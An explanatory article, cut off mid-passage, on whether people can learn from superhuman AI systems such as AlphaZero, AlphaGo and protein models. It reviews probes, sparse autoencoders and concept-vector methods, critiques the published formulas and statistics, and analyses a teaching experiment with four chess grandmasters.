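# Can people learn from AI systems that know more than they do? The evidence from chess, Go, protein and genome models

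## What it means to extract knowledge from a system that outperforms people

Some AI systems do a particular task better than the best people. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess and Go above the level of any champion, and its AlphaFold predicts the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, which nobody can do unaided. Engineers design the training process, which adjusts a vast set of internal numbers until the results are good, but nobody writes down the rules the finished system follows. Such a system may therefore hold knowledge about chess or proteins that people lack. Researchers try to recover that knowledge either from the system's outputs (the moves, predictions, proofs or explanations it produces) or from its internals (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use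 the name "microscope AI" for work on the internals in which researchers train a network on a body of data, then study the network to learn about the data.

The standard example of a machine finding something that experts had missed comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Its move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit", which presses an enemy stone down towards the edge of the board. Go players learn early to play a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, that players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. According to the Go school Go Magic, in *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*,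 the move seemed to give Lee territory because it was so far from the edge, and people saw only later that the stone linked distant parts of the board and supported several weak groups at once. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

Silver and Hassabis both helped create AlphaGo, so an outside opinion is useful. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later open-source Go program, would have played the same move after making one other exchange. This suggests that the move was good but doesn't explain the reasons for it. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo and watched from DeepMind's London office, remembers colleagues spending the next hour or two guessing at the plan. They knew exactly where AlphaGo had played but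 could not explain the move. What knowledge did AlphaGo have that the professionals lacked, and could anyone have extracted and taught it?

### Where a superhuman result comes from

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, suggest that a machine may outperform people because it computes more than they can, reasons in new ways over things they already know, or has knowledge they do not possess.

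Early chess engines used human rules of thumb and won through computation, examining orders of magnitude more variations than any player could. A grandmaster can look up what such an engine finds but cannot acquire its speed, so there is nothing to learn from it beyond the individual answers. Schut and colleagues therefore set computation aside and group new reasoning and new knowledge together as "superhuman knowledge". The two can be hard to tell apart. The shoulder hit was already an old idea in 2016, when AlphaGo found a position in which the rule about the third and fourth lines did not hold. That could count as a new fact about Go or a new use of an old idea.

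Modern game programs combine search with learning, which makes it harder to tell whether their strength comes from computation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes one network that selects moves and another that predicts the winner, both combined with a search through possible continuations. A match in 2026 offers some evidence about which part matters. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo in two games out of three with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that Shin calculated better in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage lay in judging which of the resulting positions was good. If this one teacher's reading of three games is right, KataGo's edge comes from something it learned, which one could hope to teach. Morse also thinks that no human could weigh all the details of such positions correctly, so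 a machine may have real knowledge that is too much for a person to absorb.

Schut and colleagues picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H is what people know, including the abilities this gives them, and M is the same for machines. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, and H−M is what only people have. A game analysed in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* suggests what belongs in H−M. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning had passed 90% by move 9, but its position collapsed after it fell into a trap that a person would easily have seen. The trap was set by a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. M−H is what only machines have, and it is the part Schut and colleagues want to reach. They argue that most earlier research stayed in the overlap because it looked inside networks for ideas that people could already name.

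Schut and colleagues use Move 37 as their example of M−H, the knowledge that machines have and humans lack. Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge, so the human circle has grown to include it. Extraction has worked when something in M−H becomes part of human knowledge too. The diagram is less helpful for deciding what counts as a piece of knowledge. A new chess idea is often an unfamiliar combination of familiar ones, and any description of it in words will sound like something players already knew, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

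### Reading the internals

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers. For AlphaZero, a chess position is a list of 7,616 numbers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's list by weights (internal numbers fixed by training), adds up the results, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on the new list. The last layers give the output, which for AlphaZero is a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The lists in between are called activations. Layer 19 of AlphaZero produces 16,384 numbers for every position. Because the weights stay the same from one position to the next, anything the network computes about a particular position must appear in the activations.

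A single activation need not represent a single idea. Under what Sharkey and colleagues call the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has activations by giving each property its own direction, meaning a pattern across many activations, as long as few properties are present at a time. Researchers still dispute how much real networks rely on this. Schut and colleagues' method for finding chess concepts in AlphaZero relies on the related assumption that a concept is a direction in the network's activations.

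Researchers mostly use three tools to read a model's activations. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict one chosen property from them. To test whether a protein model represents binding sites, the places where other molecules attach, researchers collect one layer's activations at thousands of positions that biologists have already labelled, then train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. If it predicts well on proteins it has not seen, that layer contains information about binding sites. A probe can only look for what people have already defined and labelled, so it is poorly suited to finding anything in M−H. It also detects only a correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that a network may never use the information a probe reads from it.

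A sparse autoencoder does without the labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active items from a long list. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, give the usual form, here with the offsets written as b and c:

h = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D h + c

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder E and the offset b turn x into scores for the items on the long list, which researchers call features. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, giving h. The decoder D and the offset c then use the few remaining features to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training favors a close match between x̂ and x while keeping h sparse.

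A toy version has two activations and three features. Let x = (4, 1), let the rows of E be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), let every entry of b be −1, and let c be zero. The encoder gives 4 − 1 = 3 for the first feature, 1 − 1 = 0 for the second and −5 − 1 = −6 for the third. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, then h = (3, 0, 0), so only the first feature is on. If the decoder's column for that feature is (1.2, 0.2), then x̂ = 3 × (1.2, 0.2) = (3.6, 0.6). This approximates the activations using one feature, with an error of (0.4, 0.4).

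People have to name a feature themselves, by looking at the inputs that activate it. Migliorini and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Boltz-2, a model that predicts protein structures, and compared the features with a public database of protein annotations. One feature matched disulfide bonds, which are chemical links that hold parts of a protein together, with an F1 score of 0.79. (F1 combines the fraction of places a feature marks that are correct with the fraction of all correct places it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Another matched the active sites of protein-cutting enzymes with a score of 0.93.

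The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to capture can matter a great deal to the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced real activations in OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. The names people give to features can be unreliable too, because people can find a plausible theme in the inputs that activate an arbitrarily chosen direction.

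Attribution methods score how much a given output depended on each input or feature. Some calculate how much the output would change if an input or feature changed slightly. Others delete the input and run the network again. The scores might show, for example, that one stretch of a sequence raised the prediction and another made no difference. The calculated scores are approximations that can be poor, and Sharkey and colleagues report tests in which some of these methods gave scores unrelated to the model. Deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, on which the network behaves oddly. Even a correct score shows only what the network relied on, not whether that was a good basis for its answer.

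### Six questions for every case

A claim to have learned something from a superhuman system can fail at six points, and evidence about one point is of little help in judging the others.

1. *Is the system ahead of people?* It can be ahead overall and wrong in the case at hand. In *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis that tested the program on endgames with known perfect solutions, KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against an exact solver, so a student who copied it would sometimes have copied an error.

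2. *Is the knowledge inside it?* Good results do not guarantee this. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, point to networks that predicted the paths of planets accurately without having learned Newton's law.

3. *Does it use that knowledge?* A probe can read a property that plays no part in the output. To test for use, researchers intervene: they change the activations and watch what happens. If they take the activations that a language model computes for "the capital of Italy is" and insert them while it processes the same phrase about France, and the answer turns from Paris to Rome, then those activations carried the difference.

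4. *Is it new?* The protein features with high scores are, for that very reason, features that biologists could already name. Many of the features that best predicted how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein were active on the small molecules themselves, where annotations are scarce, and Migliorini and colleagues could not say what those features meant. Discoveries might be hiding there, or noise.

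5. *Is it true?* A network can depend heavily on something that is only an accident of its data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Posner and colleagues cite a biological case, in which models of single cells had picked up which genes tend to be active together and not which genes control which. Their general objection is that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*".

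6. *Can people learn it?* Admiring a move is easy. The test is whether people do better afterwards on problems they have not seen. Passing it does not settle the question of truth, because people learn false rules as readily as true ones.

Most published work answers two or three of these well. Posner and colleagues conclude from the weak spots that explanation has to shape the training itself. They argue that ordinary training does not push a network to organise what it learns around causes, so an explanation cannot simply be extracted afterwards. That is a strong claim to base on mixed evidence. In some protein models, autoencoders did find binding sites and structural motifs, so the answer may well differ between systems.

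### Why games and science are good places to look

The word "superhuman" covers different situations. Chess and Go programs do the same task as human players and can play against them, so the gap can be measured in rating points or handicap stones. Sharkey and colleagues use protein structure prediction as an example of a problem that people cannot solve at all, so the standard of comparison is a structure determined in a laboratory. A protein model offers a fast substitute for an experiment, and human knowledge (H) in that field is a body of literature and databases more than a skill. Extraction would therefore have different goals in the two cases. A chess player can learn to find better moves, while a biologist would hope for a rule or a mechanism, since nobody expects to work out protein structures mentally.

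In both fields, though, people can check whether a lesson is right using something outside the machine. They can test a chess or Go idea by playing games, a claim about a protein in the laboratory, and a mathematical argument with a proof checker. Much of what people would like to know about general AI systems, including their goals, has no comparable test.

The checks differ in speed and in the resources they need, and those in chess need the fewest. Chess also has centuries of written records, which give a fair estimate of H, and a single rating scale, Elo, that covers both people and programs. Schut and colleagues chose chess for these reasons. However, Elo rates players, not single moves. When a strong program plays a move that looks wrong to every grandmaster, the quickest way to check it is with another program, as Go players did with KataGo and move 37.

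## Chess: finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games or strategic advice. It combines a neural network with a tree search. The network outputs move probabilities, called its policy, and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, called its value. The tree search explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

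Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, follows the same design, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its cycle of search and training. The search tries one continuation after another, with more visits to moves that the policy rates as probable and to moves that lead to positions with a good value. The program then plays the move with the most visits. It trains by playing against itself, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to bring the policy closer to the search's visit counts and the value closer to the actual result. Because the search looks further ahead than the network alone, the visit counts are a better guide to good moves than the policy was. Over many rounds, the network learns part of what the search finds.

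### Human concepts that AlphaZero found by itself

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether a program trained like this learns any of the ideas that chess players use. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They defined a concept as a function that computes a number from a position. For example, one simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and mobility, and the team wrote another 116.

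The researchers drew 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive and computed AlphaZero's activations for the positions. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and for many checkpoints, copies of the network saved during a million-step training run. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network served as baselines, and probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

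For many concepts the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the first ten or so layers and levelled off in deeper ones. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's value for a position using only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps the weight on each piece had settled close to the value that beginners learn. Kramnik compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results and described a similar order of learning. At 16,000 steps the program had a crude grasp of material and lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step version. Later versions improved mainly at king safety and at judging which attacks would work.

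So a self-taught network recovered a good part of M∩H, the knowledge that people and machines share, but its play developed differently from human play. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, where more bits mean more variety. AlphaZero's variety fell from 4.32 bits to 2.86 during training, while that of recorded human play rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. Separate training runs also learned different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two main third moves that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to one of them, and the other two gave over 85% to the other. A strong preference in one copy of AlphaZero therefore doesn't prove that the alternative is worse, which matters for any study that treats AlphaZero's choice as the right answer.

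McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes find correlations and that they studied the network without its search. A concept can also be present in the network but unused. For example, their probe could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from the early layers but not from the last shared layer, and the score had almost no weight in AlphaZero's value estimate. The probes also explained the later layers poorly. The score for threats became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it became very strong. The team suggested that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something outside their list of concepts.

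*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found the same decline in a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes detected six strategic concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15, where 50% is guessing. The paper calls the deeper representations "alien", but the decline could equally come from those layers choosing a move. Late layers do seem to matter for playing strength. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. At a rating setting of 2500, the components that mattered for finding a knight fork were on average 0.88 layers deeper than at 700. If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, its last layers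 are a sensible place to search for them, but not with probes, which need examples labelled with a known concept.

### From a preferred line of play to a vector

Schut and colleagues therefore worked without labels. They assumed that any reason AlphaZero's search has for choosing one line of play over another is a direction in the activations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the longer first version of the 2025 article, gives many details that the article leaves out.

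To choose positions, the team first had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a range of standard openings. They kept the 3,974 positions in which the final version and a checkpoint 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version should score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one (the preprint has 0.68). The disagreements should point to things AlphaZero learned late, when it was already very strong. They could also include choices between equally good moves, like the two replies in the Ruy Lopez.

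For each position they ran the search and extracted the line it favoured, five or ten single moves long. For comparison they took inferior lines from the same search tree. These had to have an estimated value at least 0.20 lower than the favoured line's, or a visit count lower by at least 10% of the most visited move's count. This excludes near-ties, where the search's choice may have been arbitrary. Some inferior lines branched off at the first move and others only after several good moves. The later branches force the vector to separate good play from bad play that began the same way.

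The team then looked for a vector v, with one entry for each activation in the layer, by solving this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every step t and every inferior line j

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations at step t of the favoured line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list at the same step of the inferior line that branches off at move j. The dot means multiplying the concept vector and a list of activations entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the position's score on the concept. The constraints require the favoured line to score at least as high as every inferior line at every step. For plans that work by preventing something, the team reversed the inequality. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to leave most entries at exactly zero, so the vector uses few activations. This fits the team's definition of a concept as a unit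 of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall, and standard software can find it.

A toy version has three activations and two steps. Subtract the inferior line's activations from the favoured line's, and suppose the differences are (2, 0, −2) at the first step and (2, 0, 1) at the second. Require the favoured line to win by a margin of at least 1 each time. With v = (a, b, c), the constraints are:

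2a − 2c ≥ 1

2a + c ≥ 1

The second activation never differs between the lines, so b should be 0. If c is also 0, then a = 0.5 satisfies both constraints exactly. A positive c would require a larger a to satisfy the first constraint, and a negative c would require a larger a to satisfy the second, so either would increase the sum. The answer is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The third activation also differs between the lines, but in opposite directions at the two steps, so its weight is 0.

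The problem that Schut and colleagues printed doesn't include the margin of 1 used in this example. Without a margin, the zero vector (0, 0, 0) satisfies every constraint, because 0 ≥ 0, and has the smallest possible sum, so it is always the solution to the problem as printed. The appendix to the 2023 version gives the thresholds for inferior lines and names the software package (cvxpy), but it repeats the same inequalities with no margin and no fixed length for v. The 0.20 threshold doesn't rule out the zero vector, because it only determines which lines enter the problem.

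The original code must have excluded the zero vector, because a zero vector would pass every test on new positions and the team's vectors passed only some. The usual way to exclude it is to require a margin, as in the toy case. The margin's size does not matter, because a larger margin only makes the vector longer. Lomasov and colleagues adapted the method and published a formula that also allows the zero vector, since their training loss reaches its minimum of zero when v is zero. Their vectors still separated concepts with 77–86% accuracy on standard chess, presumably because the optimiser stopped before v reached zero. Outsiders cannot check what the original code did, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and Schut and colleagues could not share them.

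A more serious difficulty is that v has 16,384 entries at layer 19, while one position supplies at most a few dozen inequalities. With so many free entries, some vector will satisfy the inequalities for almost any pair of lines, whether or not an idea connects them. So finding a vector is very weak evidence of a concept, and the case for the method depends on the tests that follow. The team expected many of their candidates to be familiar ideas or to apply to only one position.

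### Tests on concepts that people already know

Before using the method to look for unknown concepts, the team tested it on four sets of labelled ones, which covered the presence of a particular piece, the concepts in Stockfish's evaluation, the themes of the Strategic Test Suite (a collection of strategy puzzles), and standard openings. They fitted a vector on part of each set and counted how often the inequalities held on the rest. At layer 19, the inequalities held on average 99% of the time for pieces, 76% for Stockfish's concepts, 92% for the strategic themes and 100% for openings. A random direction should satisfy about half. For pieces, ten examples were often enough for nearly full accuracy.

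The Stockfish average covers a wide range. The vectors for the mobility of White's pieces satisfied the inequalities on every test pair, those for the overall material balance on 60–80%, and a few others on 30% or fewer. The high score for strategic themes does not show that each vector is specific to its theme. In that test, the positive examples were AlphaZero's favoured lines and the negative ones were lines it rated at least 0.20 worse. A direction that represented only how well a side stands would satisfy those inequalities for any theme, such as knight outposts or open files. Layer 19 feeds the value output, so such a direction may well exist there. Showing that a vector is specific would require testing it on the puzzles for another theme.

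The vectors seem to carry some specific content, though how much is unclear. When the team later compared all their vectors, known and new, they dropped 580 of 1,371 because their scores were almost perfectly correlated with those of others. Some of that overlap was expected, since Stockfish's concepts come in separate versions for the middlegame and the endgame. But when the team trained weaker copies of AlphaZero on examples of one concept, the copies improved more on statistically related concepts than on unrelated ones.

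A further test asked whether the network uses these directions. Schut and colleagues mixed a concept vector into the activations while AlphaZero's network looked at puzzles on the same theme:

new z = (1 − α) z + α β (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, α sets how strongly to mix, and β scales the added vector. With the vector mixed in, the network chose the right move more often, and vectors that had done better on held-out inequalities gave larger gains. This is better evidence than a probe can offer because the test changes the activations and measures the effect. But the best value of β was 0.01, so with α at 0.5 the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as they were. Shrinking the activations could itself change the policy, so a fair comparison would mix in a random vector of the same length. The test also covered only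 themes that people had already named, so it supports the method in general but does not show that AlphaZero uses any of the newly discovered vectors.

A chess network can contain knowledge that it doesn't use. Sandmann and colleagues read a move choice from each layer of Leela's network as if that layer were the last. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move and the final output did not. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the safety-related concepts that the late layers favoured, the network solved 71.7% of such puzzles. Search might often have corrected the choice as well, because in 97% of the puzzles the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. A direction in the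 activations can therefore represent a correct idea that is missing from the network's final move choice, so Schut and colleagues had good reason to include the search in their method.

### Filtering for concepts that can be taught

To find out which candidates were useful, the team tried to teach them to another network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions from AlphaZero's games where the favoured line scores higher than an inferior one at every step. As the student, they used the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose top move matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They reasoned that this checkpoint could play chess but had not yet learned the concept. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the others.

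Any lesson from a much stronger player is likely to help, so for comparison, other students studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students who studied prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. They also did better on random positions than the students who had studied random positions. So the prototypes may be good teaching material in general, as well as examples of a particular idea, perhaps because each has one clearly better line.

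This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team's wording connects the figure with the rule for choosing a student, and the 2023 version gives no threshold for how much a student had to improve. Most candidates may have failed because students could not learn them, in which case they were probably noise. Or even weak checkpoints may already have agreed with AlphaZero on more than a fifth of the positions, in which case the ideas were too elementary and most of the vectors probably described ordinary chess.

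The teachability filter also doesn't test whether people already know a concept. Passing it is evidence that a vector picks out a consistent set of useful positions. The published learning curves start from a checkpoint with 16,000 training steps. If that training run was comparable to the one Kramnik examined, the student network had barely learned the value of its pieces, so a concept that was new to it could be familiar to any club player.

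### Filtering for concepts that people do not know

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The team ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network. To each set they applied singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions along which data varies, in order of importance. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of the human set, and again from the first k directions of the AlphaZero set. The novelty score is the squared error using the human directions minus the squared error using the AlphaZero directions.

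Take a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) and let k be 1. If the leading direction in human games is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (0.6, 0), and the squared error is 0.64. If the leading direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the best reconstruction is (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.36. The score is 0.28, and because it is positive the concept passes. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. (The printed formula has a slip here. It builds the vector from a matrix called U, whose columns have one entry for each of the 17,184 positions, whereas a concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384 entries. The companion matrix V has columns of the right length.)

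The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the teaching test and about 17 passed both filters.

The argument that there was anything new to find rests on a related measurement, the rank of each set of activations. Rank is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the others. Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts. They found:

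| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (last shared layer) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value output) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value output) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy output) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 412 (about 5%) more directions than human games. Schut and colleagues rejected the explanation that AlphaZero's games simply contain more varied positions, because the rank at the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero. They concluded that its games may contain concepts absent from human games, so they searched layers 19 and 23.

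The input comparison does not settle the matter. Suppose the input has two entries, one for a rook on h1 and one for a pawn on h6, and the network's activations are these two entries plus a third that is 1 only when both pieces are there. One player reaches the positions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another reaches those and (1, 1). Both sets have rank 2 at the input. In the activations, the first player's positions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank 2, and the second player's also include (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank to 3. The second player has reached a combination that the first has not, but the first may understand that combination and have some reason for avoiding it.

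People do have such reasons. In the 2023 version, the team observes that grandmasters choose lines that are difficult for a human opponent and avoid risky positions that only a machine could calculate safely. Their games are therefore a poor record of what they know. The comparison is also one-sided, because both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's network, which was trained on its own games and may separate those positions more finely than positions from other players' games. A useful control would send both sets through a network trained on human games. If human games then had the higher rank, the measure would mostly reflect which games a network had trained on. Rank also counts a direction with hardly any variation the same as one with a great deal, so a gap of 5% could consist of small differences that no player would recognise as ideas.

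The novelty score avoids the last problem by starting with the most important directions, but it still has the others. It also has its own bias, because the team found the new vectors in positions from AlphaZero's games. The directions of those games might therefore rebuild the vectors better even when the ideas are old. Scoring well-known concepts the same way, after fitting their vectors to AlphaZero's games, would test this. If the bishop pair scored as novel, the score would not be measuring novelty to people. The preprint reports no scores for known concepts.

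The filter may also miss concepts that are new to people. A new combination of directions that human games already use would not count as novel, even if it surprised a grandmaster. The higher rank is a reasonable way to choose which layers to search, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero knows something people do not. Better evidence has to come from testing people, and the four grandmasters who later tried the prototypes missed most of them at first.

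### What a concept looks like to a chess player

A player can't learn anything from a vector with thousands of entries, and the method doesn't describe the concept in words, so the team used the prototypes instead. In one of them, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened Black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, but they warn that any such label oversimplifies. They also drew a graph linking each new vector to known concepts that tend to appear in the same positions. The graph linked one new concept to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but it contained 29% of all possible links, so a link carries little information.

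Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, instead required concepts to be readable from the start. They had language models write simple rules as short programs that return yes or no for a position, and kept the rules that held more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Their method needs no access to an engine's activations. It explains a good move by picking out the rules that hold after it but not after a weaker move.

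Their test for such rules would also be useful for vectors. It uses three groups of positions. The first group followed the good move, and the second followed the weaker one. The third, called "nearby negatives", begins with the same good moves, but the player then makes a mistake and loses the advantage. A rule such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups by accident, but it fails on the third because the pawn is still on d6 after the mistake. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups. When the researchers simply asked eight language models for explanations, the average scores were between 0.03 and 0.17, compared with 0.17 to 0.30 with the new method. The inferior lines that branch off late in AlphaZero's search resemble nearby negatives, although Schut and colleagues used them mainly to fit their vectors.

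Most of the rules Press and Golubev describe are familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations to the simpler ones 59.9% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. Readable rules have mostly covered familiar ideas, and they explain only part of what makes a strong engine's move good. The vectors from AlphaZero may go beyond what people already know, but a player can learn from them only by studying examples.

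## Chess: what four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues could not put their concepts into words, but they had example positions for each one. A player who studies a few examples of a concept and then finds the right move in new examples may have learned it. Schut and colleagues tried this with four of the world's best players.

### The experiment

In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues thank the four participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan (a former women's world champion), Maxime Vachier-Lagrave (a former world blitz champion) and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700. Kramnik had worked on the earlier study of how AlphaZero learned chess, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well. The published scores don't identify the players.

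The experiment had three phases, and the players worked at home in their own time:

- In Phase 1, each player had two hours to choose moves in 12 or 16 positions, which the team called puzzles. There were four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players also wrote down their thoughts.
- In Phase 2, they had one hour to study the same puzzles alongside the lines that AlphaZero's search favoured, with a few alternatives.
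- In Phase 3, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

That allows about ten minutes per puzzle in the solving phases and five in the study phase, or slightly less for the player with 16. The players saw no concept labels on the puzzles. The team randomly assigned puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3, and gave the players different concepts to test more of them.

The correct answer was always AlphaZero's move. If a player chose that move but gave the wrong reasons, the team marked the answer wrong. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not always the same as playing well. The puzzles again came only from positions where the slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose another move, so that version would have scored zero despite being far stronger than any person. The team did not require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the next best, because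 that would have left mostly puzzles with a quick tactical win.

Some of the "wrong" answers were therefore reasonable. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero made a rook move where several other moves were just as good, and Schut and colleagues list this puzzle as a shortcoming of their method. In another, AlphaZero's pawn move forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have kept playing without risk and hoped for a mistake.

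### The scores

All four players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its lines:

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player gained 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16, as the 2023 version implies. The first player accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. The players' gains didn't correspond to their ratings.

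The team tested 13 concepts. Scores rose on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles divided by 13 concepts is 0.85. But the standard error, which measures how far an average might be off by chance, can't be right.

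Players solve whole puzzles, so the change for each concept is a whole number. The changes must include 8 gains, 3 zeros and 2 losses, and they must add up to 11. The least scattered set that fits is five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. For that set:

sum of squared changes = 5 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 25

variance = (25 − 11² / 13) / 12 ≈ 1.31

standard error = √(1.31 / 13) ≈ 0.32

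Any other set that fits has a larger standard error. The square of 0.32 is about 0.10, so the published figure may be a variance that somebody forgot to convert to a standard error. Outsiders can't check this, because the team withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

The correction greatly weakens the evidence. With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven standard errors above zero, which chance would almost never produce. With 0.32, it is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, giving a p-value of about 0.02. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) A sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, gives weaker evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur in 112 of 1,024 cases, so p is about 0.11. Comparing the totals, 13 of 52 and 24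 of 51, again gives p of about 0.02, but that test treats all 103 answers as independent when they came from only four people.

The grandmasters probably agreed with AlphaZero more often in Phase 3. The size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 40 percentage points even if the answers were independent. The gain alone doesn't show that they learned the concepts, because other things could have raised their scores.

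### One concept learned and one not

On the concept that Schut and colleagues describe most fully, the score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In one of its Phase 1 puzzles, the grandmaster made the natural move, developing White's bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 first (written 9.Bg5, because it is White's ninth move). Black can chase the bishop away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so the position is the same as after the natural move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

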